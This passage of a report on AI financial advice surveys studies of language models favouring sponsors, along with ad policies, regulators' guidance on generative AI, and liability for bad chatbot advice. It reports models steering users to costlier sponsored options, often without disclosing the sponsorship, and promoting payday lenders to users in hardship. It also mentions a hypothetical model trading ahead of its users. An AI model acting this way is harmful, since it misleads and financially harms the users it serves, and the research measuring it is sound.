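A preference is legally a conflict of interest only if the adviser has something to gain from it. Suppose a model tends to recommend Vanguard's funds. For an independent adviser who charges a flat fee, this is a bias, and the duty of care applies because the adviser needs a reasonable basis for the recommendation. If Vanguard used the model, the same preference would benefit the firm, and the duty of loyalty would apply too. The firm couldn't defend itself by showing that nobody intended the preference.

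### Models told to favour a sponsor

The best evidence on sponsorship comes from flight booking rather than investing. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as booking assistants and suggested, but did not require, that they favour certain sponsoring airlines. When the user asked for a recommendation, the model could choose a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

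In a second experiment, the user had already chosen an airline that wasn't a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative, and GPT-5.1 did so 88% of the time. The last column below shows how often each model failed to disclose the sponsorship when it did this.

| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Raised a sponsored flight without disclosing the sponsorship |
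|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% |

Claude recommended the sponsored flight least often of the five models but was the worst at disclosing the sponsorship. A firm therefore can't infer from a model's fairly neutral recommendations that it will also disclose conflicts. None of the models made false statements about the flights, so fact-checking would not have revealed the problem. A firm would be safer writing its own conflict disclosures and displaying them automatically than relying on the model to mention conflicts.

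Telling a model to be loyal didn't work reliably either. When the researchers told the models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsored flight less often. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often in almost every condition, frequently over 90% of the time.

Wu and colleagues also varied the customer's wealth and the commission rate, and modelled the log-odds of a sponsored recommendation as

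α + β(*c*ₙ − *c*ₛ)/*w* + γ*rc*ₛ.

Here *c*ₙ and *c*ₛ are the prices of the ordinary and sponsored flights, *w* is the customer's wealth, and *r* is the commission rate. β measures how strongly the model responds to the customer's extra cost relative to their wealth, γ measures how strongly it responds to the company's commission, and α is its starting tendency. Most models responded to the customer's cost, but their response to the commission was inconsistent. This may be partly because some already recommended the sponsored flight so often that a higher commission could hardly make them recommend it more. If the pattern holds for funds, disclosing the size of a commission won't help clients much in judging how far the sponsorship swayed the model.

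The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to customers who seemed well off (64%) than to those who seemed poor (49%). An adviser owes both groups the same loyalty, even if overcharging the rich may seem less harmful.

One test involved a user in serious financial trouble. The researchers told the models to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost, when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never suggested these lenders, but each of the other nine models did so at least 60% of the time.

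*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work on ten open models and two older OpenAI models. On average, the open models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time and the OpenAI models 53%. Both OpenAI models promoted payday loans in all 200 trials. However, the study counted promotions by keyword search, so a reply that warned against payday loans would have counted as promotion. The researchers read 30 replies and estimated this error rate at below 2%, but even if none of those replies had been miscounted, the true rate could still be up to about 10%.

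They also found that when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the open models' rate fell to 1% and the OpenAI models' rate to zero. Few clients will know to ask, but a firm could have its assistant produce such a table every time. The table may work less well for investments, because two flights on a similar schedule differ mainly in price, while two funds can differ in risk, tax treatment and much else.

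A model can also favour a sponsor through tone. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) compares how models describe sponsored and ordinary books. Models told to persuade used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for ordinary ones, and added warnings or doubts 55 points more often to the ordinary books. Outright invention was rare. Models that placed sponsored books among the results without being told to persuade described both kinds in much the same way.

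According to *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), Salvi and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,012 participants and found that a persuasive chatbot led many more of them to choose sponsored books than ordinary search placement did. The participants weren't clearly less satisfied, judging by whether they would rather keep the book or take a dollar. This offers investors little reassurance, because they may not discover for decades how much a fund's fees have cost them.

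*Selective Elicitation* simulates a shopping agent that can influence a sale through the questions it asks. An investment assistant could do the same during the client interview. If it never asked about credit-card debt, it wouldn't learn that the client should repay the debt before investing. The firm would then have more money to manage, and the recommendation wouldn't look biased.

All the frontier models in these tests now have successors, which may behave better. The tests relied mostly on written instructions, but Wu and colleagues point out that a company could instead build in the preference by using training rewards or adjusting the model's internal activity. *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026) describes controlling a model's investment bias with a single neuron. A company could use such a method to remove a bias or to add one that would not appear in any written instruction.

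### Preferences that nobody paid for

Models favour some investments even without a sponsor. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with thousands of requests that varied the budget, time horizon, risk tolerance and market conditions. Among shares, the models consistently favoured Apple and Microsoft. The study measured concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 if a model recommends every product equally often and approaches 1 if it nearly always recommends the same few. If a model names one fund 91 times and nine others once each, the index is 0.81. The models averaged 0.92, and prompts designed to reduce the bias didn't remove it.

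A high Gini index doesn't prove that the advice is bad, because a sensible adviser who recommended the same three cheap index funds to almost everybody would also score very high. Gemini 1.5 Flash named only 12 mutual funds in the whole experiment, which could reflect either sound selection or a failure to consider alternatives. The results for shares are more worrying, since it's hard to see why such varied requests should so often produce a recommendation of Apple. These models date from 2024 or earlier.

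Lee and colleagues found a similar preference for large companies across most of the models they tested, and warn that a model's views may conflict with those of the institution using it. A firm's assistant could therefore keep departing from the firm's carefully researched list of funds. The order of the list can matter too. *Your AI, On a Dial* cites research in which models' choices between two investments depended partly on which came first. If a firm always lists its own funds first, it may benefit from this bias without telling the model to prefer them.

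### Advertising and referrals in chatbots

OpenAI began running ads in ChatGPT in early 2026. OpenAI reported in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that the ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August. By October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the service and it was available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Google had already put ads in its AI search summaries in 2025.

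In its launch announcement, OpenAI ruled out ads near sensitive or regulated topics. In April, the company changed its policy so that conversations about financial advice were "no longer categorically blocked" for ads, according to Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals*. A spokesperson said OpenAI wasn't widely placing ads in such conversations but might do so in limited circumstances.

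OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, allow American brokerages, investment services and financial planners to advertise if OpenAI approves them individually. The policies exclude alternative investments, such as gold bullion, and generally exclude financial ads outside the United States. They also keep ads out of conversations that reveal serious financial hardship, which should prevent situations like the payday-loan experiment. An advertiser that passes customers to another company must disclose this before collecting their personal details, but this rule doesn't require anyone to tell the user what OpenAI earns from the ad.

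Nobody seems to have published figures on how often ads appear beside investment questions. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* reports that SE Ranking, which sells ad-tracking software, found ads on 26% of about 50,000 commercial prompts in the United States in July. Those prompts covered 20 subjects, and most people's questions to ChatGPT aren't commercial.

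In the flight experiments, the model that wrote the answer knew who the sponsors were. ChatGPT, by contrast, uses separate systems to select ads and write replies, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). If the separation holds, an advertiser can't pay for a more favorable answer. But OpenAI still gains from longer conversations, which have more room for ads. And a user just advised to open a retirement account may take the brokerage ad underneath as part of the advice.

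OpenAI is also testing business-sponsored agents that users can talk to after clicking an ad, according to its *Reimagining advertising with AI*. If it lets a brokerage sponsor one, a single click would take a user from a general-purpose chatbot to a broker's sales channel. The agent's recommendations would presumably be the brokerage's own, and Regulation Best Interest would apply to them.

Advertising also affects whether the developer is an adviser. SEC staff accept that compensation can come from someone other than the person receiving the advice, so ad revenue makes it harder to argue that a free chatbot gives advice without compensation. Letting sponsors influence answers would also weaken a defence based on *Lowe*, so OpenAI has a legal as well as a commercial reason to keep advertising separate from answers.

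### The record of human advisers

Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, used public disclosure records to study all financial advisers registered in the United States between 2005 and 2015. They found that 7% had a record of misconduct, such as a settled customer complaint or a regulator's sanction. At some of the largest firms, the figure was over 15%. About a third of the advisers with a record were repeat offenders.

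About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs. But 44% of those were working in the industry again within a year, often at firms that employed more people with similar records. Misconduct was more common at firms that served ordinary savers, and in counties with more elderly and less educated residents.

These figures can't be compared directly with the sponsorship experiments. The 7% covers whole careers, includes offences unrelated to conflicts of interest, and leaves out undetected ones, while the experiments measured how models behave when asked to favour a sponsor. But the record does show, as the Mullainathan study did, that using a human adviser instead doesn't fully solve the problem of loyalty.

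*Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (2025) argues that AI advisers, unlike people who depend on commissions and sales targets, need not have any self-interest. That is true of the model, which earns nothing, but the firm that runs it still has revenue targets. At a firm with 1,000 human advisers and an average misconduct rate, about 70 have a history of misconduct, which clients can look up. If the firm's AI assistant has an instruction that puts the firm's interests first, it could affect every client who uses the assistant, and clients have no public register to check. But the firm can delete the instruction within hours, and the instruction won't move to a competitor, as an adviser with a history of misconduct might.

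### The SEC's 2023 proposal and its withdrawal

On 26 July 2023, under its chair Gary Gensler, the SEC voted three to two to propose rules on brokers' and advisers' use of predictive data analytics. One of its main arguments was that software can spread a conflict of interest quickly. According to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025), the proposal aimed to stop firms from using such technology to influence investors' behaviour in ways that benefit the firm and harm the investor.

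The proposal would have required a firm to examine each relevant technology it used with investors and identify any use that took the firm's own interest into account. If that use put the firm's interest ahead of investors', the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect. Disclosure and consent would not have been enough, which was the main departure from existing law. The SEC argued that complex models are difficult to explain to clients, and that a stream of personalised prompts can influence people faster than they can read the disclosures.

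Critics objected most to the breadth of the proposal. It covered any analytical or computational "function, algorithm, model, correlation matrix, or similar method or process" used for certain purposes, such as predicting or guiding investment behaviour, according to *SEC Withdraws Several Proposed Regulations*. Firms feared it would include spreadsheets and simple retirement calculators. They also argued that existing duties dealt with conflicts, and that the SEC had no good reason to abandon disclosure for one kind of tool. 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration* reports that the Insured Retirement Institute, an industry group, said the rule could chill innovation and make it harder to serve clients.

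The SEC, by then under new leadership, withdrew this proposal and 13 others on 12 June 2025. It does not intend to issue a final rule, and any future rule would require a new proposal, according to its notice of withdrawal, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025). Because the rule had never taken effect, the withdrawal removed no existing duty.

The critics were right that the SEC's proposed rule was too broad. A retirement calculator doesn't need the same scrutiny as a model trained to increase trading. But the SEC had a good point about disclosure, and later evidence of models failing to mention sponsorships supports it. A narrower rule, covering only systems that talk to clients or are trained on clients' behaviour, would have addressed much of the objection.

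### Consent to a preference that the firm can't explain

Suppose an American adviser's AI assistant must choose a fund for the 61-year-old's $90,000 of shares. The two funds again follow the same index and charge 0.85% and 0.05% a year. The assistant picks the expensive one, which now belongs to the adviser's firm and earns it $765 a year from this client. In 200 test conversations where either fund would fit the client, the assistant picks the firm's fund 140 times, though nothing in its instructions favours that fund. When the firm removes its name from the fund's description, the assistant still picks it 136 times, and the firm's engineers can't explain why.

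The firm has a conflict of interest because it earns more when the assistant picks its fund. It also knows that the assistant favours that fund, so a notice that the assistant "may" favour the firm's products is not enough. The firm could instead tell clients what it earns from each fund, that the assistant chooses the firm's fund in about seven cases out of ten, and that the firm doesn't know why.

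This would arguably be full and fair disclosure. The law requires an adviser to explain the conflict and how it could affect the advice, not how the adviser's mind works. No human adviser can fully account for an unconscious preference either, and few could state how often it changes their recommendations. By that standard, the firm would be telling clients more than most do.

But the client may not be able to use the information. They can't tell from a 70% rate whether the preference affected this particular recommendation, and the rate could change with the next model update. An ordinary saver may also not know how to judge a firm that can't explain its own advice. Under the SEC's interpretation, a firm that can't disclose a conflict well enough for the client to give informed consent should eliminate the conflict or reduce it until such disclosure is possible. When the SEC was drafting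 this passage, the asset manager Allianz commented that it had never encountered a conflict it couldn't fully disclose. A language model with an unexplained preference for the firm's own fund may well be a conflict that a firm can't fully disclose. For investment advisers, the 2019 interpretation therefore already contained part of what the SEC proposed in 2023.

Even if the client consented after disclosure, this recommendation wouldn't be in their best interest, because they would pay 17 times as much to follow the same index. Consent matters more if the two funds cost the client the same and are equally suitable, but only one pays the firm. The firm could then remove its fund from the list, or credit the client with whatever it earns from the fund. If it credited the client, the model might still choose the firm's fund 70% of the time for reasons nobody understands. The firm would no longer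 profit from that choice, but it would still need a reasonable basis for recommending the fund.

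## Who bears the duty when software gives the advice

If an assistant gives unsuitable or disloyal advice, a regulator can fine the firm and the client can bring a claim against it, but neither can penalize the assistant itself. Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT who co-wrote *One Size Fits None* with Jillian Ross, sees this as a major obstacle to trusting language models with money. In April 2026, he said that AI clearly has the financial expertise already but lacks a fiduciary duty, according to PYMNTS's *MIT Expert Finds Limits in AI's Ability to Offer Financial Advice*.

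### Lo's argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- A duty to put the client first needs someone who can suffer for breaching it.
- A language model can't suffer for a breach.
- So a model's promise to put the client first "has no teeth".

Human advisers who breach their duty face regulatory penalties, civil liability and sometimes criminal charges (Woods, 2026, *AI and Financial Agents with MIT CSAIL Professor Andrew W. Lo*). The threat of punishment gives them a reason to resist temptation even when the client would never notice. In *Want to use AI to plan your retirement?*, Vereckey reports Andrew Lo's example of a model that trades ahead of its users' orders to profit from them. Lo says such models "will not go to prison" and that users must bear responsibility until the models can.

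This argument is about accountability, so it would apply even to a model that gave excellent advice. Lo has become much more optimistic about the quality of models' advice. GPT-5.2's reply to someone who had lost a quarter of their savings impressed him because it began with sympathy before giving advice.

Lo and Ross (2024), in *Generative AI from Theory to Practice*, had already argued that a model can play a financial adviser convincingly but seems to lack the sense of responsibility that the law requires of human advisers. They suggested something like natural selection for models. Trainee advisers improve through feedback from mentors and clients, and those who don't improve may have to leave the industry. Developers could similarly keep the versions of a model that serve clients well and discard the rest. That might produce better behaviour, but it isn't deterrence in Lo's sense because,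 as far as anyone knows, a discarded version doesn't lose anything it was trying to keep.

Lo and Ross's newer paper, *My Co-Pilot, My Friend*, compares language models with robo-advisers on the duties of care and loyalty. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Lo & Ross on Large Language Models and Fiduciary Duty* (2026), it proposes research on "normative frameworks, compliance modules, and regulatory co-design", which are roughly standards of conduct, software that applies them, and rules that regulators help to design alongside the technology. This research could make breaches rarer even if the model cannot suffer, but clients would still need somebody to compensate them for any remaining breaches.

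Woods reports that Lo also plans to train a model on American laws, regulations and court cases about financial ethics and release it free to the public. By Lo's own argument, that model's promise would also be unenforceable unless a firm took responsibility for it. Lo and Ross also concede that the same legal knowledge could help a model evade the rules. Their example is a model told to minimise someone's tax while keeping the chance of an audit below 1%, but no longer required to obey the law.

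### The reply that the firm owes the duty

The law doesn't require a fiduciary to be able to suffer. Companies have long served as trustees and advisers, though they can't be imprisoned. ZwillGen's *The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026) notes that fiduciary duty has been tied to human conscience for centuries, but the Supreme Court held in *Capital Gains* that an adviser can breach the duty while honestly believing in its advice.

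Lo's first premise is therefore wrong as a statement of law, at least if "suffering" means what it does for a person. It is more convincing as a claim about incentives, but a firm has incentives too, since it can lose money, clients and its licence. If the firm promises to put the client first and can pay damages if it breaks that promise, the client doesn't need one from the model.

Regulators already hold firms responsible for their software. Lo and Ross mention Knight Capital, a large American broker that lost about $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of a faulty trading program. The SEC later fined Knight $12 million for inadequate controls, without having to decide whether the program itself was at fault.

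The best-known ruling on a chatbot comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. When he sought the money, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but a financial firm would be unwise to try the same defence.

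Lo is right, though, that replacing a human adviser with an AI assistant removes a deterrent, because a human adviser at a firm faces personal penalties on top of the firm's and an AI assistant faces none. That deterrent is real but weaker than Lo's examples suggest, since many American advisers who lose their jobs over misconduct soon find new ones.

The deterrent for the firm itself can also be too weak. If a breach earns a firm *G*, being caught costs it *C*, and the chance of being caught is *p*, the firm should expect to lose from the breach only if *pC* > *G*. In the Schwab case, the SEC put the profits and interest at about $52 million, and the firm paid $187 million in total. A firm that expected the same terms would be deterred only if it thought the chance of being caught was above 52/187, or about 28%. Legal costs and lost customers, which this leaves out, would lower the threshold.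 AI advice raises the chance of being caught, because regulators can search a written record of every conversation, but it can also raise *G*, because one hidden instruction can earn money from every client at once.

### When the firm can't predict or explain an answer

If an employee gives negligent advice at work, the firm is generally liable, even if it supervised the employee well. A model isn't a legal person, so it can't be negligent. A client who sues for negligence may have to show that the firm itself was careless in choosing, testing or monitoring the model.

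Suppose a firm tests its assistant thoroughly, but the assistant still gives unsuitable advice in one in 5,000 conversations. Over a million conversations, 200 clients get bad advice, even though the firm may have taken all the care a court would expect. If human employees had negligently given the same advice, those clients could have held the firm liable.

The conduct rules close much of this gap because they bind the firm directly. A British firm must ensure that each personal recommendation is suitable, however rarely its assistant makes mistakes. American brokers need reasonable grounds for each recommendation, so a broker could argue that its test results justified trusting everything the assistant recommended. That defence should fail if the customer's own messages ruled the recommendation out, because the broker must have grounds for believing that the recommendation suits that customer,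 and the tests only measure the assistant's general performance. No court or regulator seems to have decided the point.

Caspi, Felber and Gillis, in *Generative AI and the Future of Financial Advice Regulation*, argue that language models are so complex that it will be almost impossible to prove whether they comply with existing rules. This seems too pessimistic about suitability. A reviewer can see that 90% in shares doesn't suit a client who must keep $140,000 without understanding the model's parameters. The transcript contains both the client's facts and the recommendation, which is better evidence than most people have after a phone call with a human adviser.

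Caspi and colleagues are closer to the truth about loyalty. A recommendation of the firm's own fund may be innocent or disloyal depending on why the assistant made it, and one transcript won't show the reason. The firm can run hundreds of test conversations to find out, and a regulator can demand the results, but a client usually can't do either.

An unexplained recommendation is also harder for the client to judge. ImpactAlpha's *Fiduciary duty in the age of AI* argues that advisers have failed if their only explanation is "because the algorithm said so". Asking the model for a better explanation doesn't solve this, because models can cite facts about a client that didn't affect their advice. Even if a firm can't explain how the model arrived at a recommendation, it can still explain why the recommendation fits the client, which is mostly what the suitability rules require.

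Many firms use a model that another company built. The developer can retrain the model, but the client usually has no contract with the developer, and the firm's contract may limit what it can recover from the developer. So the duty falls on the firm, which knows less about the model. There is a good case for this, since the firm decides what the assistant may do and the client shouldn't have to work out which supplier made the mistake. But it puts pressure on developers only if advisory firms can negotiate strong contracts with them, and a small firm probably can't.

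### What regulators tell firms

Regulators have mostly told firms that their existing duties apply to generative AI, and then suggested how to meet them.

FINRA's *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (Regulatory Notice 24-09, 2024) creates no new requirements for American brokers. FINRA's rules apply whether a broker builds a tool, buys one, or gets it as a feature of software it already has. The broker should evaluate the tool before using it and make sure the broker can still comply with the rules. If the broker uses generative AI to help with supervision, such as reviewing employees' emails, its procedures should cover data privacy and the model's accuracy and reliability.

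FINRA's standards for communications also apply whether a person or a machine wrote the text. A supervisor must generally approve a message in advance if it will go to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. A chatbot's reply to one customer normally falls below that number, so a broker may need advance approval for a standard sales message but not for thousands of individually written ones, although it must still supervise them.

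FINRA went into more detail in its December 2025 annual oversight report, which has a new section on generative AI. It covers AI agents for the first time, as Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) notes. FINRA suggests that brokers log prompts and outputs, record which model version they used and when, and have people check the outputs. A summary by the consultancy iason lists the risks FINRA sees in agents, including exceeding their intended scope, taking actions that are hard to audit, and having misaligned incentives. FINRA expects brokers to adapt their written supervisory procedures as their use of technology changes, according to DLA Piper's *FINRA flags generative AI risks and governance expectations* (2025). The report isn't binding, but GRC Report's *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Sharpens Focus on AI, Cyber Risk, & Market Integrity* says FINRA's examiners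 will look at how brokers manage AI and outside suppliers in practice.

The SEC relies on its existing rules for investment advisers, which require written compliance policies that are reviewed yearly. Its examination priorities for fiscal year 2026 included whether firms describe their AI accurately and supervise its use adequately. For automated advice, examiners also planned to check whether recommendations fit investors' profiles, which is the most demanding check because a firm can't pass it with a well-written policy alone.

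The FCA doesn't plan any extra rules for AI, according to its page on its approach. It relies mainly on the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime, both unchanged after the Mills Review, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*. Grant Thornton's *Embedding Consumer Duty in an AI governance framework* reports that firms remain responsible for customer outcomes even when an AI system acts autonomously. Buzzacott's *The FCA's approach to AI* notes that the existing rules on outsourcing and complaints also apply.

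The Senior Managers Regime comes closest to a legal answer to Lo. A firm must give named managers responsibility for parts of its business. If the firm breaks a rule, the FCA can fine or ban the responsible manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. So a particular person at a British firm can suffer for a breach involving its AI assistant, even though the assistant can't. It is hard to know which steps are reasonable when no manager can predict every answer the assistant will give. Early in 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on the assurance it expects from senior managers.

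The FCA responded on 19 October with examples of good and poor practice, drawn from its supervisory work and from firms' trials in its AI testing programmes (FCA, *AI in financial services*, 2026). *Law & AI* (LawFuel, 2026), a summary from the law firm Latham & Watkins, groups the examples under the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. It advises firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the examples and to have evidence ready for supervisors. The FCA also warned about "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, 2026). In November it added that firms must communicate transparently (O'Hanlon, *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations*, 2026).

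Lawyers expect tougher supervision and enforcement. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* says the FCA has detected failings at more than 200 financial companies. That figure covers AI use across financial services, so it doesn't show that 200 firms have given bad investment advice.

In a May 2024 statement on AI in retail investment services, the EU securities regulator ESMA said that a firm's management body is responsible for the firm's decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. ESMA also expects managers to understand how their firm uses AI. The statement covers employees who use public chatbots for work without their managers' knowledge. ESMA expects unusually detailed records, including the data sources, the algorithms, and any changes to them. A firm that rents a model from a developer may have trouble supplying all of these details.

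Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission went further in a circular of November 2024. It classes investment advice, recommendations and research from a language model as high-risk uses. For these it expects firms to validate and monitor the model, test whether its answers hold up when the wording of the prompt changes, and tell clients that they are dealing with AI. It also expects a human to check the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the user. (The EU's AI Act, by contrast, doesn't list investment advice among its high-risk uses, although it does list credit scoring.)

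| Regulator | Supervision | Records | Vendors | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | A system and written procedures tailored to the business | Business communications, generally for three years; logs of prompts, outputs and model versions suggested | Same rules for bought and built tools | Suggested for outputs |
| SEC (investment advisers) | Written compliance policies, reviewed yearly | Communications about recommendations and advice, for five years | Adviser keeps its duties and should oversee outside developers | No specific rule |
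| FCA | Named senior managers; monitoring of customer outcomes | Suitability records, usually for at least five years | Firm stays responsible for outsourced work | No general rule |
| ESMA | Management body understands and oversees the firm's AI | Data sources, algorithms, decision processes and changes | MiFID II outsourcing rules | Warns against over-reliance; no check of every answer |
| Hong Kong SFC | Senior management oversight; model validation and monitoring | Usual records of advice and the reasons for it | Careful selection and continuing checks | Factual check before high-risk output reaches the user |

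Of the five regulators, only Hong Kong's expects a person to check each piece of advice before the client receives it. A firm that followed this literally couldn't let an assistant advise clients instantly. The check covers only factual accuracy, but a fund can be wrong for a client even if every fact given about it is correct. The firm therefore also needs someone or something to check suitability.

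### Enforcement over false claims about AI

In March 2024, the SEC brought its first cases over investment advisers' false claims about AI. Delphia, a Toronto firm, had said that it used its clients' data and machine learning to predict which companies were about to succeed, but it didn't have that capability. Delphia admitted to SEC examiners in 2021 that it hadn't used the data, yet it kept making such claims. It paid a $225,000 penalty.

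Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised expert AI-driven forecasts. The SEC found these claims false or misleading. The firm also advertised tax-loss harvesting that it didn't offer, and it improperly tried to limit its liability to clients through a clause in its contracts. It paid $175,000, and neither firm admitted or denied the findings.

In October 2024, the SEC settled a similar case against Rimar Capital, whose founder had raised almost $4 million with false claims about an AI trading platform. He and a board member paid $310,000 in penalties. In February 2025, the SEC set up a unit for cyber and emerging technologies, with fraud involving AI among its priorities.

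Like most of the robo-adviser cases, these cases concern claims made about the technology. The SEC doesn't appear to have penalised a firm because a language model gave a client unsuitable advice. This may mean that few firms let models advise clients unsupervised, or that such cases are hard to find and prove. Either way, the penalties so far give firms more reason to check what they say about their AI than to test the advice it gives.

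Private lawsuits are just as scarce. The best-known dispute over AI investing involved a Hong Kong businessman, Samathur Li Kin-kan, who put money into a fund that a computer system called K1 traded automatically. K1, which wasn't a language model, searched news and social media for signs of investors' mood. After K1 lost more than $20 million in a day in 2018, Li withdrew his money. The manager, Tyndaris, sued for unpaid fees, and Li's company counterclaimed for about $23 million, alleging that Tyndaris had exaggerated what K1 could do. This claim too was about the sales pitch, and the dispute doesn't seem to have produced a ruling on who is responsible for the software's trades.

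No published judgment or arbitration award appears to address investment advice from a language model to an ordinary saver. Some cases may have gone unnoticed, because FINRA arbitrators usually don't give reasons and many claims settle privately.

### One loss, with an authorised firm

Suppose a broker's assistant recommends the 90% portfolio to the 61-year-old, who has told it about the $60,000 and the $140,000. Shares fall by 35%. After the planned spending, the client has $104,400 left, while the suitable portfolio would have left $148,500. The client lost $75,600 on the investments but would have lost $31,500 even with suitable advice, so a fair claim is for the remaining $44,100.

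The American client starts by complaining to the broker. If the broker refuses to pay, most brokerage contracts require FINRA arbitration. For a claim this small, a single arbitrator usually decides on the documents unless the customer asks for a hearing. The client can't sue directly under Regulation Best Interest, because the SEC said it wasn't creating a new private right to sue. But arbitrators can consider negligence and similar claims, and the conduct rules help show what a careful broker would have done. The transcript should make this a strong case, but the client may not collect if the broker has gone out of business. The industry's protection fund, SIPC, replaces missing cash and securities when a broker fails but doesn't cover bad advice.

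In *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979), the Supreme Court held that an investment adviser's clients can't sue for damages under the Advisers Act. They can ask a court to cancel the advisory contract and return what they paid under it, but they have to seek compensation for investment losses under state law or the contract. So the SEC is the main enforcer of the federal fiduciary duty, and some of the enforcement that Lo finds missing for AI advisers is also missing for human ones.

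A British client with the same figures in pounds has an easier route to compensation. The firm has eight weeks to answer the complaint. The client can then go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for consumers and decides what is fair and reasonable. It would probably try to put the client in the position they would be in had the advice been suitable, and £44,100 is well within the maximum it can award. The decision binds the firm if the client accepts it. The client could instead sue for breach of the suitability rules. The client cannot sue for breach of the Consumer Duty, but the ombudsman can take it into account.

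If the British firm has failed, the Financial Services Compensation Scheme can pay up to £85,000 for bad investment advice. None of these routes requires the client to explain how the model works or identify its developer.

### The same loss, with a general-purpose chatbot

If a general-purpose chatbot gives the same recommendation and the client places the trades through an ordinary online broker, the broker isn't responsible for the choice because it recommended nothing. The developer is neither a FINRA member nor someone who works for one, so FINRA arbitration doesn't cover it, and neither do the British ombudsman and compensation scheme. The client has to bring a civil claim against the developer.

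The developer of a general-purpose tool is usually easy to identify, but it is harder to find a duty that the developer owed and broke. Caspi and colleagues, however, say that no clearly identifiable person or corporation can be held liable for such a tool's advice. Chatbot companies have contracts with their users and are subject to consumer law, so IBTimes UK's *MIT Professor Warns AI Can Give Financial Advice* also goes too far when it says that they legally owe their users nothing.

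The contract is unlikely to help the American client much. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) finds that AI providers generally don't agree to act as fiduciaries in their consumer terms, which commonly leave users with the risk of relying on the answers. OpenAI's American terms have limited its liability to the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the previous year. For a $20 monthly subscription, that is $240, or about half a percent of the client's claim.

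British consumer law gives clients more protection. A company must provide a service with reasonable care and skill and can't contract out of that duty, and unfair terms don't bind consumers. But the client would still have to show that the developer breached that duty, and no British court seems to have decided what reasonable care means for a chatbot that gives investment advice.

Negligence claims are difficult in both countries because courts are reluctant to award compensation for purely financial losses. The client would generally have to show that it was reasonable to rely on the answer, and a British court would also ask whether the developer had taken responsibility for it. A warning to consult a professional weakens the client's claim, while an invitation to connect bank accounts and ask what to do with the money strengthens it.

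Product liability probably won't help either. The EU's new directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, but it covers injury, damaged property and lost data rather than purely financial losses.

Marks (2026) argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that courts could already do better for users. On this view, a company that deploys an AI system owes fiduciary duties within the scope of what the system has undertaken to do, and standard terms shouldn't be able to disclaim them. A chatbot that explained what a bond is would create little duty, but if it read the 61-year-old's accounts and told them what to buy, its deployer would owe them care and loyalty on that question.

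This is an attractive answer to Lo because it identifies a company that can pay even when no firm holds a licence. It also fits how courts have long recognised fiduciary relationships from the facts. But courts often respect a clear statement that a company isn't taking on such a role, so Marks needs them to give the terms less weight and look at how the product behaves. Sebastian Benthall, a researcher at New York University's law school, calls the question of who is responsible "really unresolved", according to PYMNTS. TeachPrivacy's *AI Companies Should Have Information Fiduciary Duties* makes a related proposal that AI companies owe a duty of loyalty over the information users entrust to them. That could stop a developer from exploiting the client's account data, but it wouldn't necessarily make the developer liable for an honest mistake about shares.

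The client could also argue that the developer was giving regulated advice without permission. In the United States, a client who won on this point might be able to cancel the contract and recover the subscription fees, but not the $44,100. In Britain, if an unauthorised adviser's regulated advice leads someone to make an investment agreement with an authorised firm, that agreement can be unenforceable against the customer, who may then recover the money from the authorised firm. In *Adams v Options UK* (2021), the Court of Appeal applied this rule to a pension provider whose customer had come through an unauthorised introducer. An online broker that did not know its customer had used a chatbot would have a good chance of persuading a court to enforce the agreement anyway, but a broker that had partnered with the chatbot's developer would be at greater risk.

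Few people would bring such a case over £44,100 when the law is this uncertain and the legal costs could exceed the claim. Many people are exposed to the problem, though. A Lloyds Banking Group survey found that 56% of UK adults, about 28 million people, had used AI for financial questions in the previous year, according to PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice*. Most of those questions presumably did no harm. But for now, a user who loses money after following a general-purpose chatbot's advice will usually bear the loss.

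## How a firm could design an AI adviser and show that it complies

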